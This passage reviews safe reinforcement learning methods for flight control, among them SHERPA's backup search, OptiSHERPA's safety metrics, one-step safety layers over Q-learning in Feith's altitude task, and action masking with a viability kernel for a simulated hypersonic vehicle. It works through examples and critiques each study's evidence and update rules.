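The designer sets the reaching interval ε separately for each part of the state. If the search finds a backup, the algorithm allows the learner's action. If it doesn't, the algorithm tries other actions, and it can still use the backup it found at the previous step.

The closeness condition is needed because an aircraft can be within its limits and still be unable to avoid a fatal state, as in the stall example. Mannucci and colleagues call such states *lead-to-fatal*. The warning sensor cannot detect them, since the fatal state may still be far away. But if a vehicle can return exactly to a state it has visited, it can repeat the inputs it used from there and fly the same loop indefinitely, as long as its dynamics don't change, so it can't be in a lead-to-fatal state.

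SHERPA only requires the vehicle to return near a visited state, which is a weaker condition than returning to that exact state. In an unstable vehicle, a small difference at the start of the loop grows with each repetition. Pollack notes that designers choose ε, the allowed distance from the visited state, heuristically, so this part of the safety argument depends on their judgement.

### A worked example

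Suppose the state is just the bank angle φ, and an aileron command a changes it in one time step:

φ(t+1) = φ(t) + g a

The algorithm has only bounds on the control gain g, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The aircraft starts with wings level and detects no danger within 10°, so the known safe set runs from −10° to 10°. The only visited state is 0°, and ε is 2°.

The learner first proposes a command of 9°. The resulting bank angle could be anywhere from 7.2° to 10.8°, and part of that range is outside the known safe set, so the algorithm rejects the command.

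It then proposes 6°, which gives a range of 4.8° to 7.2°. This is inside the set, so the algorithm searches for a backup. The opposite command, −6°, changes the bank by between −4.8° and −7.2°, giving a final range of −2.4° to 2.4°, which is too wide. A weaker return command would leave the top of the range further from level, and a stronger one would push the bottom further past it, so the algorithm rejects 6° as well.

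A command of 4° passes because it leads to between 3.2° and 4.8°, and −4° then brings the aircraft to within 1.6° of level. If the true gain is 1, the aircraft banks to 4° and detects no danger up to 14°. The known safe set now extends to 14°, and 4° joins the list of visited states. When level flight was the only visited state, 5° was the largest command with a backup. With 4° also on the list, a command of 6° from there passes. It leads to between 8.8° and 11.2°, and −7° then brings the aircraft back to between 0.4° and 5.6°, where every angle is within 2° of either 0° or 4°.

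Much of this caution is unnecessary. The gain is unknown but fixed, so a command of 6° followed by −6° returns the aircraft to level whatever the gain is. Interval analysis, which SHERPA uses to compute its ranges, allows the gain to be 1.2 on the way out and 0.8 on the way back. Pollack found that the ranges grew too quickly even under moderate uncertainty, and instead ran each backup through several complete models, each with fixed parameters. In the example, testing gains of 0.8 and 1.2 separately would permit a first command of up to 8.3°. However, the bound then holds only with some probability, because a handful of sampled models may not cover the real vehicle.

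Neither technique helps if the bounds are wrong. If damage or a modelling mistake meant the true gain was 2.5, a 5° command that the algorithm had approved would bank the aircraft to 12.5°, outside the initial known safe set.

### From a search to a ranking

Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, report that SHERPA avoided the dangerous states in a simplified quadrotor simulation. They developed OptiSHERPA for systems where SHERPA is not sufficient. When a control input affects the important quantity only through several intermediate ones, the vehicle takes longer to return to a visited state, and the range of predicted states may grow too wide before it arrives.

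OptiSHERPA replaces the search for a backup with a ranking of a few short commands, using *safety metrics* that Mannucci and colleagues had tested in the 2016 paper. The designer divides the state space into tiles and uses the bounded model to work out in advance which tiles each action might lead to. In flight, the algorithm looks up the tiles where each command might end and picks the command with the best score. This takes less computation than the search, and the designer can limit the computation by restricting the number of commands.

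The 2016 paper compares two metrics. The *operative metric* gives a tile 1 point if the vehicle has visited it, 0 if it is known to be safe, −100 if it is unknown and −1,000,000 if it may be fatal, then averages the points over the group. A single possibly fatal tile among 20 therefore lowers the average far more than 20 unknown ones would. The *proximity metric* turns the closeness condition from a requirement into a preference by favouring commands that end near a visited tile and penalising a wide spread of outcomes.

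In these simulations, the metric alone determined every action, and no reinforcement learner was trying to do a task. The results therefore show how long the vehicle survived while exploring, but not how much a learner would have learned.

The quadrotor flew in a room 10 metres square at up to 1.2 metres per second, starting from the centre. It could steer left or right, pitch forward or back, or do nothing. The model gave the quadrotor's acceleration only to within 0.24 to 0.6 m/s² and its turning rate only to within 45° to 60° per second. A warning came on when the quadrotor was within 2.5 metres of a wall, and a run counted as complete after 150 seconds without a failure.

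The second task was to keep an aircraft within 80 feet (24 metres) of its starting altitude for 60 seconds without stalling. The elevator had four settings, 2° or 4° either way, and its effectiveness was uncertain by 5%. The warning came on when the aircraft was within 30 feet of the altitude limits or 6° of the limits on angle of attack.

| Action selection | Quadrotor: runs completed | Quadrotor: mean duration | Aircraft: runs completed | Aircraft: mean duration |
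|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 9.7 s | – | 6 s |
| Operative metric | All | 150 s | 15.7% | 15.4 s |
| Proximity metric | 44% | 80.5 s | 22% | 35 s |

Mannucci and colleagues do not report how many runs these percentages are based on. Both metrics clearly did better than random actions, but in the altitude task at least 78% of runs still ended in failure, even though the elevator's effectiveness was known almost exactly.

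### Why the aircraft lost height

The elevator takes time to change the angle of attack, which was already a problem in the stall example, and even longer to change the altitude, because the flight path has to change first. The commands lasted at most half a second. In Mannucci and colleagues' aircraft model, full elevator for that long changes the altitude by less than a foot, while an aircraft already descending at 2° loses about five feet. The candidate commands therefore led to altitudes that differed little compared with the 6.4-foot height of the tiles, so the metric had little basis for choosing between them.

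In a typical run with the operative metric, the aircraft began a shallow descent and the controller did not correct it, because every state within the next half second looked safe. After about 13.5 seconds, no command looked safe, so the controller picked an action at random, and the run soon failed. The quadrotor did better because steering changes its heading at once and its commands lasted up to 2.5 seconds, long enough to turn away from a wall.

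Longer commands would let the algorithm predict further ahead, but would also widen the predicted ranges. The proximity metric partly avoids this problem by keeping the aircraft close to conditions it has already flown, so descents tend to stay shallow. In some runs, however, the controller settled into a steady descent that continued until the aircraft reached the altitude limit.

The 2018 article demonstrates OptiSHERPA on altitude control and describes the algorithm as able to handle such systems safely. The earlier results suggest that this safety depends heavily on the choice of metric and on how far ahead the algorithm looks. Ranking the options also gives up part of SHERPA's safety argument, since the best of several commands may still be unsafe.

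### When the search runs out of time

SHERPA's argument has a practical weakness because the algorithm may not find a backup in time, even when one exists. Pollack's experiments show how much this matters. They combined SHERPA with *curriculum learning*, in which a learner practises on easier versions of a task before attempting the full one.

The first experiment simulated three masses in a row, connected by springs and dampers. One spring pushed where a normal spring would pull, which made the system unstable. The learner had to bring the masses to rest while keeping the outermost one within a fixed distance of its starting point. SHERPA had estimates of the spring and damper constants accurate to within 25%. At each step it could try up to five actions, with up to ten attempts at a backup.

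Pollack ran 25 trials of each of three set-ups. Without SHERPA, the learner broke the limit many times before it learned to stabilise the system. With SHERPA, it broke the limit less often, especially early on, but learned more slowly, and SHERPA often failed to find a backup within the permitted number of attempts. In the third set-up, the learner practised with one mass, then two, then three. It broke the limit considerably less often than in either of the other set-ups and learned about as well as in the first, though results varied more between trials.

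The curriculum helped because Pollack had SHERPA predict each backup with the learner's current policy in control. A policy that already stabilises the system makes the possible trajectories converge, so more backups end close enough to a visited state. With an untrained policy on an unstable system, the trajectories spread apart. SHERPA's protection was therefore weakest at the start of learning, when the learner most needed it. Training on easier tasks first improved the policy that SHERPA used to predict backups.

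The slower learning is probably due in part to SHERPA's interventions, which produced no usable training data. Pollack's method can learn only from actions that its own policy chose, so it had to discard the data collected while SHERPA was in control.

Pollack then applied the same idea to a simulated Parrot quadrotor that had to stay within 30° of level and below 3 metres per second. The learner first controlled pitch alone, while a simple hand-designed controller handled roll and yaw, and then both pitch and roll. It broke the limits less often and came closer to the best possible policy than a learner that started with the full task. This was a proof of concept in idealised conditions, with perfect sensors, no wind and motors that responded instantly. The learner also received the exact control effectiveness in advance, which the Citation's controller twice got wrong.

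Even with these small search limits, the algorithm did not run in real time. Pollack set the limits mainly to save computation, so a faster computer might allow a longer search that finds more backups. But each extra state or uncertain parameter makes the search harder, and an aircraft has many of both. *Safe Curriculum Learning For Linear Systems With Unknown Dynamics* (De Buysscher, 2021) continued the Delft work on safe curricula for systems the designer knows less about.

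### Safe actions with no way back

Requiring a return to familiar states also rules out some safe actions. Suppose an aircraft loses an engine at high altitude and can no longer hold its height. Descending is safe and necessary, but if altitude is part of the state, no backup can return the aircraft to a state it has already visited. SHERPA would have to reject every action, including the descent. The safety argument excludes this case because it assumes that the dynamics do not change, but engineers want controllers that learn in flight for cases like this.

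A milder form of the problem appeared in the quadrotor simulations. In some runs with the proximity metric, the drone entered a steady turn early on and circled safely for the rest of the run, exploring almost nothing.

Pollack suggests narrowing the model's bounds with flight data, as the drone does in the later canyon flights. In the one-dimensional example, knowing the gain to within 5% instead of 20% would raise the largest permitted first command from 5° to about 9.5°. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, have the learner head for the states where it expects to learn the most, but allow only actions that are safe under every plausible model. The learner may never reach those states, but it keeps improving its model on the way. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a safety layer that uses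 several backup policies and trains an additional one by reinforcement learning, which enlarges the set of states from which the layer can guarantee safety.

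## A safety layer over Q-learning in a simple altitude task

In Pollack's experiments, SHERPA's search for a backup was too slow to run in real time. A check that needs much less computation uses a linear model to predict only the next step. If the prediction crosses a limit, the safety layer changes the command just enough to keep the prediction within that limit. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues developed this method in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) for machines such as robots and data-centre cooling units. Feith adapted it to flight control and first tried it on a very simple simulated aircraft.

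### The closest safe command

Let c be a quantity with an upper limit C, such as the pitch rate. Let a be the list of control movements, and g the list of their effects on c at the next step. The model is

c(t+1) ≈ c(t) + g·a

The layer receives the proposed action a_p and looks for the action a that

minimises ½|a − a_p|² while keeping c + g·a ≤ C

If a_p already satisfies the limit, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the closest permitted action lies exactly on the limit, and the shortest way there runs along g, so a = a_p − λg for some number λ. Putting this into c + g·a = C gives

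λ = (c + g·a_p − C) / (g·g)

The top of the fraction is the predicted excess over the limit. When there is no excess, the layer sets λ to zero.

Suppose the pitch rate is 9° per second, the limit is 10° per second, and each degree of elevator changes the pitch rate by −2° per second. The learner outputs −1°, which would raise the pitch rate to 11° per second. The excess is 1° per second, so λ = 1/4 and the executed action is −1 − 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5°. The pitch rate then rises to 10° per second.

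With one control surface, the formula only finds the deflection that reaches the limit, but with several it also divides the correction among them. If a second surface had half the elevator's effect, the same excess would give λ = 0.2, and the elevator would move back by 0.4° and the second surface by 0.2°.

Dalal and colleagues used a small neural network to calculate g from the state, and trained it on 1,000 episodes of random actions before reinforcement learning began. They then tested the layer in four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. With the layer, the learner never crossed a limit in any of ten runs per task, and it learned faster than it did without the layer. They also tried penalising the learner for coming near a wall, but a significant share of episodes still ended at a wall with each of the six penalty zone widths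 they tested.

That perfect record excludes the 1,000 random episodes, which ended whenever the ball or spaceship hit a wall, and an aircraft cannot collect data that way. The random actions also had to vary within each episode. When Dalal and colleagues held one random action throughout, the network predicted more accurately but the safety layer worked less well. In the Citation trials, too, good predictions did not guarantee good control.

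### Where the formula breaks

Dalal and colleagues assume that at most one limit determines the correction. Their layer calculates λ for every limit and applies only the correction with the largest λ. Because λ depends on the units, the layer can pick the wrong limit. Suppose the same −1° of elevator would also raise the load factor by 0.1 to 2.53, just over a limit of 2.5. For this limit λ is 0.03/0.01 = 3, compared with 0.25 for pitch rate. The layer would therefore correct only for load factor and send −0.7°, which takes the pitch rate to 10.4° per second, still above its limit. Choosing the largest correction instead would pick the right limit, since pitch rate needs 0.5° and load factor only 0.3°. The error probably made little difference in their tests, where every limit was a distance to a wall.

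When two limits bind at once, correcting for one may break the other, so comparing sizes is not enough. *CALOS* (2026) describes a quadrotor safety layer that chooses three torques under five limits. At most three independent limits can bind at once, so the layer solves the problem for each of the 26 possible sets of up to three limits and keeps the permitted answer closest to the proposal.

Sometimes no elevator command satisfies every limit, as when one requires at least −0.5° and another at most −0.8°. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) report in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even small numerical errors can leave the calculation without a solution, so the layer needs a fallback command. They also found that correcting an action only to the edge of the safe set tends to leave few safe actions at the next step, and several unsafe proposals in a row can quickly use up the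 remaining safety margin.

A wrong model causes worse problems. If each degree of elevator actually changes the pitch rate by −4° per second, the corrected command of −0.5° raises it to 11° per second. If the model has the wrong sign, as in two of the Citation trials, the layer predicts that −1° will lower the pitch rate to 7° per second and allows the command, which actually raises the rate to 11° per second. The layer also halves a command of +1°, which would have lowered the pitch rate.

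The formula also fails for quantities that take more than one step to respond. In the incremental model, the elevator does not affect the angle of attack at the next step, so g is zero and the formula divides by zero. Dalal and colleagues dealt with inertia by tightening the limits, for example by keeping the ball a tenth of the box's width away from the walls. A fixed margin is crude for an aircraft, because the margin needed to avoid a stall grows with the square of the pitch rate.

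Basler (2021), in *Safe Exploration with Safety Layer and reward shaping*, found that the layer worked well when hazards lay at the edges of the space and less well when they were scattered through it. Adding penalties to the reward helped when hazards were scattered. The hazards in a flight envelope lie mostly at its edges, so the method suits it better than it suits an obstacle course.

### Feith's altitude task

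Feith's simulated aircraft has a height h and a vertical speed u, both in whole steps, and three possible actions: −1, 0 and +1. It moves according to

u(t+1) = u(t) + a(t)

h(t+1) = h(t) + u(t) + a(t)

The aircraft must stay within five height steps of its starting altitude and must not climb or descend faster than two height steps per time step. Leaving these limits ends the episode with a reward of −50. Otherwise, each time step earns 1 minus a fifth of the difference between the actual and commanded altitude. The commanded altitude is a sum of three randomly chosen sine waves and sometimes goes outside the limits, where the aircraft should not follow it.

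The learner is a Q-learning table with the same learning rate (0.2) and discount factor (0.8) as in the earlier example. Its state is the altitude error and the vertical speed. It explores by *softmax*, which picks each action with probability proportional to e^Q, so actions with higher Q-values are more likely but every action remains possible.

Feith's safety layer receives the limits in advance but has to estimate the dynamics. It fits a linear model by least squares to a rolling window of recent steps and uses this model to check each proposed action. If an action would cross a limit or lead inevitably to crossing one, the layer replaces it with the closest safe action.

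The second check matters even in this simple task. Suppose the aircraft is three steps above its starting altitude and climbing at a speed of 1. An action of +1 takes it to a height of 5 and a speed of 2, both still within limits. But even the strongest correction, −1, then takes it to a height of 6, which is outside them. The layer therefore has to reject the +1. Of the 55 combinations of height and speed within the limits, only a height of 5 with a speed of 2 and its mirror image at the bottom leave no action that keeps the aircraft within them. The other 53 form a forward invariant set if the layer allows only actions that stay among them.

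Feith ran 500 episodes of up to 100 steps, with and without the layer. After episode 250 the control worked in reverse, so +1 did what −1 had done before.

### An easy aircraft to keep safe

With the layer, no episode ended early, before or after the reversal. Without it, the learner left the limits many times while learning. The layered learner also improved faster at first, which Feith attributes to its longer episodes. The learner updates once per step, so an episode that lasts 100 steps supplies ten times as many updates as one that fails after ten. The advantage may therefore be smaller per step flown than per episode. Total reward per episode also favours a learner that merely stays in the air longer.

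The absence of failures is weak evidence that the layer would be safe on real aircraft, because the simulated aircraft is almost ideal for it. Its dynamics are exactly linear, and there is no sensor noise or delay. Each equation of the model has three unknown coefficients, so three sufficiently varied steps determine them exactly. The action also changes the height immediately, unlike the elevator in Mannucci and colleagues' altitude task.

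The control reversal was also an easier test than it sounds, because it happened between two episodes and Feith's pseudocode rebuilds the layer from a few exploratory actions at the start of every episode. The layer could therefore have a correct model of the reversed aircraft before the learner issued its first command. No layer checked these exploratory actions, but from level flight in the middle of the range, breaking a limit takes three pushes in the same direction. If the control had reversed during an episode, the window would have mixed data from before and after the reversal. With equal amounts of each, the estimated effect of the control could have been close to zero.

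### Safe, but barely tracking

Feith measured tracking with two ratios, and lower is better for both. TPM₂ takes the square root of the summed squared errors over the whole episode and divides it by the same quantity for the commanded signal. TPM∞ divides the largest error by the largest commanded value. For comparison, Feith flew a tuned PID controller, a conventional design that responds to the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The figures cover only the episodes before the reversal.

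| Measure | Q-learning | Q-learning with safety layer | PID controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM₂ | 27.4 | 1.28 | 0.29 |
| TPM∞ | 3.98 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

An aircraft that ignored the command and held its starting altitude would score 1 on both measures, so the layered learner did worse than that on TPM₂. Some of its error arose because the layer, by design, stopped it from following commands outside the limits. The average also includes the early episodes, in which it had learned little. But Feith also saw it oscillate constantly, and notes that in a real aircraft this could cause excessive loads and discomfort.

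The score of 27.4 without the layer probably exaggerates the difference in tracking. The commanded signal starts at zero, so in an episode that ends after a few steps, the calculation divides the error by a very small number. Much of the improvement from 27.4 to 1.28 may come from longer episodes.

Softmax probably contributed to the oscillation. An error of one height step reduces the reward by only 0.2, so the entries for different actions can be close together. If they are 4.0, 3.8 and 3.6, the learner picks the best action only 40% of the time and the worst 27%. A penalty of −50 separates the entries much more, but the layered learner never received one.

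### The entry that could not change

After the reversal, the PID controller was useless, while both learners adapted within about 75 to 100 episodes. The layered learner then levelled off below its earlier performance, but the unlayered one kept improving. Feith's explanation is that a value is harder to unlearn when the learner receives no negative reward, especially if softmax is choosing between similar entries.

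A more specific problem seems to be that the program never updates the table entry for an action the layer rejects. In the pseudocode, after the layer has checked the proposed action, the program overwrites it with the executed action and updates the entry for the executed action. This update is correct, because the reward and the next state resulted from the executed action.

This does little harm before the reversal. All entries start at zero, and the entries for actions that track well rise towards 5, the value of receiving a reward of 1 at every step with a discount factor of 0.8. The entry for an action that the layer always blocks stays at zero, so the learner seldom proposes that action, even without a penalty.

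After the reversal, the same rule can preserve a bad habit. Consider an aircraft climbing at the maximum speed of 2 when it needs to slow down. The entries in this table are invented, but the effects follow from Feith's equations:

| Action | Effect before | Entry before | Effect after | Entry later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slows the climb | 4 | Always blocked: would exceed the speed limit | 4 |
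| 0 | Keeps climbing | 3 | Keeps climbing | 2 |
| +1 | Always blocked: would exceed the speed limit | 0 | Slows the climb | 3.5 |

Before the reversal, the learner proposes −1, the correct action, 72% of the time. Afterwards the layer blocks −1 at every height, so the entry for −1 stays at 4 however long the learner trains. Even once the other two entries are accurate, the learner proposes −1 57% of the time, and the layer replaces it with 0 wherever that is safe. The learner proposes +1, now the correct action, only 35% of the time. The outdated 4 also spreads to other entries, because Q-learning uses the highest entry of the next state in its update. Climbing at full speed therefore looks more valuable than it is.

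The learner without the safety layer updates the outdated entry after a single crash. It takes action −1, exceeds the speed limit and receives a reward of −50, which lowers the entry from 4 to −6.8. It can keep improving because the simulator supplies a new aircraft.

Feith is right that the learner with the safety layer lacks negative feedback, but it gets no feedback at all on actions the layer blocks. Making the ordinary tracking reward harsher would therefore not change a blocked action's Q-value. Feith did not test this explanation separately, and softmax may also have hindered learning by choosing almost at random between actions with similar Q-values.

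### Giving the rejected action a value

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to update the rejected action as well as the executed one. The learner can give the rejected action a penalty or the reward that the executed action earned. In the example, sharing the reward would pull the entry for −1 down towards 2, the value of action 0, which usually replaces it. With entries of 2, 2 and 3.5, 69% of the learner's proposals would be +1. The learner might still propose unsafe actions, so the layer would have to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues say the layer must also stay on if the learner uses the penalty.

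Experiments have given conflicting results on whether to penalise the learner when the layer intervenes. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the only learner to find the best path received no penalties, and it ranked three actions so that the layer could pick the first safe one. Krasowski and colleagues got the opposite result with a simulated quadrotor that could move in only two dimensions. Penalising interventions gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, averaged over five learning algorithms.

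The tasks may explain the difference. The quadrotor had to hover well inside its limits, so avoiding interventions also helped it hover. When the best safe action lies at a limit, a large penalty can drive the learner away from it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) reports that a low penalty worked best in a navigation task of this kind. In Feith's task the command sometimes leaves the permitted range, so a large penalty could have worsened tracking near the limits.

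Alshiekh and colleagues also show that a learner keeps its usual convergence guarantee under a safety layer, provided the layer's response to a given situation does not change over time. Feith's layer had to change when the control reversed. It also used the aircraft's height, which was not part of the learner's state, so it could allow an action at one height and replace it at another while the learner's state was the same. Sharing the reward with the rejected action would then mix the results of different executed actions in one Q-value.

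In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) avoid the problem by choosing the safe action with the highest value instead of the one closest to the proposed action. In the example, the closest safe action to −1 is 0, with a value of 2, but the best is +1, with a value of 3.5. They also restrict the Q-learning update to safe actions in the next state, so that an outdated entry for a blocked action cannot affect the other entries. A controller for a simulated hypersonic vehicle achieves the same effect by removing forbidden actions from the learner's choices.

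This is simple with three actions but harder when the elevator can move to any angle. Feith's later controller for a simulated Citation is an actor-critic with continuous commands. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the same fault can arise in such methods. If the critic trains only on executed actions but the actor uses the critic's values for its proposed actions, the actor relies on estimates for actions the critic has never trained on whenever the layer intervenes.

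## Q-learning with forbidden actions removed: a hypersonic vehicle

*Action masking* removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses, whereas Feith's layer replaced them after the learner had proposed them. Masking is practical when there are only a few possible actions. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) defines a mask as a function m(s, a) that equals 1 if the learner may take action a in state s and 0 if it may not. With a mask, the proposed action is always executed, so there are no interventions.

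*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies masking to a simulated hypersonic vehicle, which flies at more than about five times the speed of sound. The learner is a Q-learning table. The state consists of altitude, speed, flight-path angle (the angle between the vehicle's path and the horizontal) and mass, which falls as the engine burns fuel. The 20 actions combine five angles of attack from 3° to 15° with four throttle settings from 25% to 100%.

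The simulated vehicle reaches each new angle of attack instantly. A real one would have to rotate first, so the model leaves out the delay between moving the elevator and changing the angle of attack, which caused problems in the stall example.

### Hard limits and a soft box

Five hard constraints represent physical failure, and breaking any of them ends the episode. Two of them limit the Mach number, which is speed divided by the speed of sound.

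| Quantity | Formula | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic pressure | ½ρV² | Maximum |
| Load factor | Lift / weight | Maximum, upwards or downwards |
| Heating rate | k√ρ V³ | Maximum |
| Mach number | V / speed of sound | At most 15 |
| Mach number | V / speed of sound | At least 4 |

Here ρ is the air density, V is the speed and k is a constant. The Mach limits match those of the modelled engine, which produces no thrust outside that range.

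Six soft constraints set a minimum and a maximum for altitude, speed and flight-path angle. In the simulation they neither end an episode nor rule out any action. Rastgoftar instead defines a *safety box* around the cruise condition, with altitude within 8,000 metres of 35,000 metres, speed within 800 metres per second of 2,500, and flight-path angle within 5° of level. The vehicle may leave the box, and the box affects only the learner's reward. Inside it, the learner pays small penalties for deviating from cruise. Outside it, the learner loses 50 points at every step, and more the further away it is, but earns credit for moving closer.

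Despite its name, the box may contain unsafe states. Dynamic pressure is about 26 kilopascals at cruise but about 160 in the box's lowest, fastest corner. Rastgoftar gives no values for the limits on dynamic pressure, load factor or heating, so the corner may exceed one of them. The safe state space depends only on the hard constraints.

### A descent that cannot be saved

Like the aircraft diving near the ground, a hypersonic vehicle can be within every limit and already unable to avoid exceeding one. Suppose the load factor limit is 3, the dynamic pressure limit is 50 kilopascals, and the vehicle is descending at 10° from its cruise altitude and speed. Its dynamic pressure is about half the limit.

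At this speed, however, a pull-up at the load limit turns the flight path by less than half a degree per second. Levelling out takes about 22 seconds, during which the vehicle descends nearly 5,000 metres into air about twice as dense. If the speed stays the same, the dynamic pressure reaches about 55 kilopascals. The vehicle must therefore exceed one limit or the other, but a one-step check would not detect the problem until many seconds later.

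### Deleting actions until nothing changes

Rastgoftar looks for such states before learning begins. The calculation divides the state space into cells and uses the model to predict which cell each action leads to. It then applies two rules:

- Delete every action that breaks a hard limit or leads to a deleted cell.
- Delete every cell that has no actions left.

It repeats both rules until a round deletes nothing. Here is an invented example with five cells and two actions, a low and a high angle of attack:

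| Cell | Low angle leads to | High angle leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | Cruise | Mach number below 4 |
| Cruise | Shallow descent | Climb |
| Shallow descent | Steep descent | Cruise |
| Steep descent | Low and fast | Low and fast |
| Low and fast | Too much dynamic pressure | Too high a load factor |

In the first round, the calculation deletes the high angle in the climb and both actions in the low and fast cell. That cell has no actions left, so the calculation deletes it too. In the second round, it deletes the steep descent because both actions there lead to a deleted cell. In the third round, it deletes the low angle in the shallow descent but keeps the high one. The fourth round changes nothing.

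Three cells and four actions remain. A one-step check would have removed only the three actions that break a limit immediately. The learner could then have chosen the low angle in the shallow descent, and two steps later every action would have broken a limit.

The remaining cells form the *viability kernel*, which *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines as the set of states from which the system can avoid failure at all times. From any state outside the kernel, the system fails in finite time. If the learner takes only the remaining actions, the kernel is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside it stays inside.

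In describing the simulation, Rastgoftar adds a stricter test that also removes cells from which the vehicle cannot reach a designated goal set. A vehicle that could fly safely forever but could not get back to the goal set would pass the first test and fail this one.

### Why the update must ignore forbidden actions

Forbidden actions must be masked in the table update as well as in the learner's choices, because Q-learning updates the table using the best entry of the next state. Suppose a step earns a reward of −1 and leads to a state with two permitted actions, worth −5 and −6. A third action is forbidden there, so the learner has never tried it and its entry is still the initial 0.

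With a discount factor of 0.8, the correct target is −1 + 0.8 × (−5) = −5. If the update counts the forbidden action, the target becomes −1 + 0.8 × 0 = −1. At a learning rate of 0.2, an entry with the correct value of −5 then rises to −4.2, and it keeps rising towards −1 with each visit. The inflated value spreads to earlier states. Rastgoftar prevents this, as Gros and colleagues do, by taking the maximum only over the actions permitted in the next state.

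Ordinary Q-learning would eventually correct the 0 by trying the action, although *An Information-Theoretic Optimality Principle for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that unlearning such optimism can take a prohibitive number of interactions. A mask prevents the learner from ever trying the action, so it would never correct the 0. Because forbidden actions are most common near the limits, the error would make states there look the most valuable and draw the learner toward them.

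Rastgoftar's learner has a milder version of this fault. To avoid abrupt commands, it chooses among the permitted actions closest to its previous one, but its update target still uses the highest value among all permitted actions. If the action worth −5 is a large jump from the previous action and the one worth −6 is a small change, the learner takes the one worth −6, but the target uses −5.

Penalising forbidden actions instead of masking them can cause a different problem when the policy is a neural network. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) shows that as the learner makes an invalid action less likely in the states it visits, it also makes that action less likely in unvisited states where it is valid. A table avoids this because its entries are separate.

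### One simulated flight

The simulation started with about 10,000 cells, and Rastgoftar does not report how many remained after the deletions. Episodes lasted up to 400 steps. Each one normally began where the last had ended, so that the learner could practise long recoveries. If the vehicle had broken a hard limit, it restarted at cruise instead.

The results consist of a single flight by the trained controller. The vehicle starts with its flight-path angle outside the box and its altitude and speed inside. It levels out, enters the box and stays there while gradually approaching the cruise condition, and it breaks no hard limits during the flight.

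This is weak evidence. The mask is meant to keep the vehicle safe while it learns, but Rastgoftar does not report how often the vehicle broke a hard limit during training, or give any figures for tracking error. The reward settles near zero, but an altitude error of 1,000 metres lowers it by only 0.04 points per step, so a fairly large error would hardly show. Rastgoftar also does not compare the masked learner with an unmasked one, so the study cannot show whether the mask prevented any failures or slowed learning.

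The vehicle stayed inside the box, more likely because of the reward than the mask, which enforces only the hard constraints and permits actions that leave the box. Rastgoftar, however, says this result demonstrates that the mask provides forward invariance.

Other systems provide better evidence that restricting actions during training helps. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated car to follow another closely without crashing. A learner that could choose only safe actions during training had a 39% lower cost than one that trained freely and had its unsafe actions corrected afterwards.

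### What the cells hide

Rastgoftar's guarantee applies to the cells, but the vehicle moves continuously. The calculation tests each cell at one representative point, and the vehicle may behave differently at other points in the same cell.

With 10,000 cells and four variables, the grid has about ten divisions per variable. Even if it covered only the safety box, each cell would be 1,600 metres tall. A vehicle descending at 5° takes nearly four seconds to get from the middle of such a cell to the bottom. Rastgoftar does not give the length of a time step, but if it were one second, the predicted altitude level would not change during the step. The same could happen with speed, flight-path angle and mass. In the calculation, the vehicle would then be able to descend forever without getting any lower, and looking ahead would add little to a one-step check.

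Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, point out that calculations on a finite grid can classify unsafe states as safe. To prevent this, they simulate one step from the centre of a cell and draw a region around the result, large enough to contain the next states of all the other points in the cell. An action counts as safe only if every cell that this region touches is safe. In the descent example, the region would extend into the cell below, so the calculation would account for the loss of height.

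A less demanding approach is to test more points. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues did this for a simulated ball that a player has to keep bouncing. With four test points per cell, their safety layer let the ball stop bouncing in at least one run. With 16, they found no failures in a million runs, which is statistical evidence and not a proof.

Smaller cells also reduce the error, but the table grows quickly. Halving the width of Rastgoftar's cells in all four variables would give 160,000 cells, or 3.2 million entries with 20 actions. Adding pitch rate and elevator position at ten divisions each would increase the original 10,000 cells to a million, and a model with 12 variables would need a trillion.

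*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) needed 1.43 million cells even for the bouncing ball, which has only two continuous variables. A coarser grid forbade more actions, and sometimes all of them. Neighbouring cells often permit the same actions, so the program could merge the cells into 2,972 regions, but only after calculating the full table. Describing the ball by its mechanical energy instead of its height reduced the grid to 1,300 cells. Aircraft also trade height for speed, so a similar change of variables might help there.

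### When the vehicle differs from the model

The calculation also assumes that each action has exactly one outcome. If a gust can turn the low angle at cruise into a steep descent instead of a shallow one, the action is unsafe, but the calculation does not account for this. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter definition of the viability kernel, which requires the controller to avoid failure under every possible disturbance. A mask based on this definition is more conservative because it forbids the low angle at cruise even in calm air.

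Damage can invalidate the calculation. If the vehicle loses lift and choosing the high angle in a shallow descent now leads to a steep descent, the shallow descent is no longer viable. Choosing the low angle at cruise is then unsafe because it leads to a shallow descent, but the old mask still permits it. Only the climb and cruise cells remain viable, and the controller would need a new model to determine this.

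The method needs a model that predicts the outcome of every action in every cell. With such a model, one can calculate the best policy directly, without exploration. Learning in flight is useful where the real vehicle differs from the model, but those differences can also invalidate the mask. Rastgoftar leaves model uncertainty to future work.

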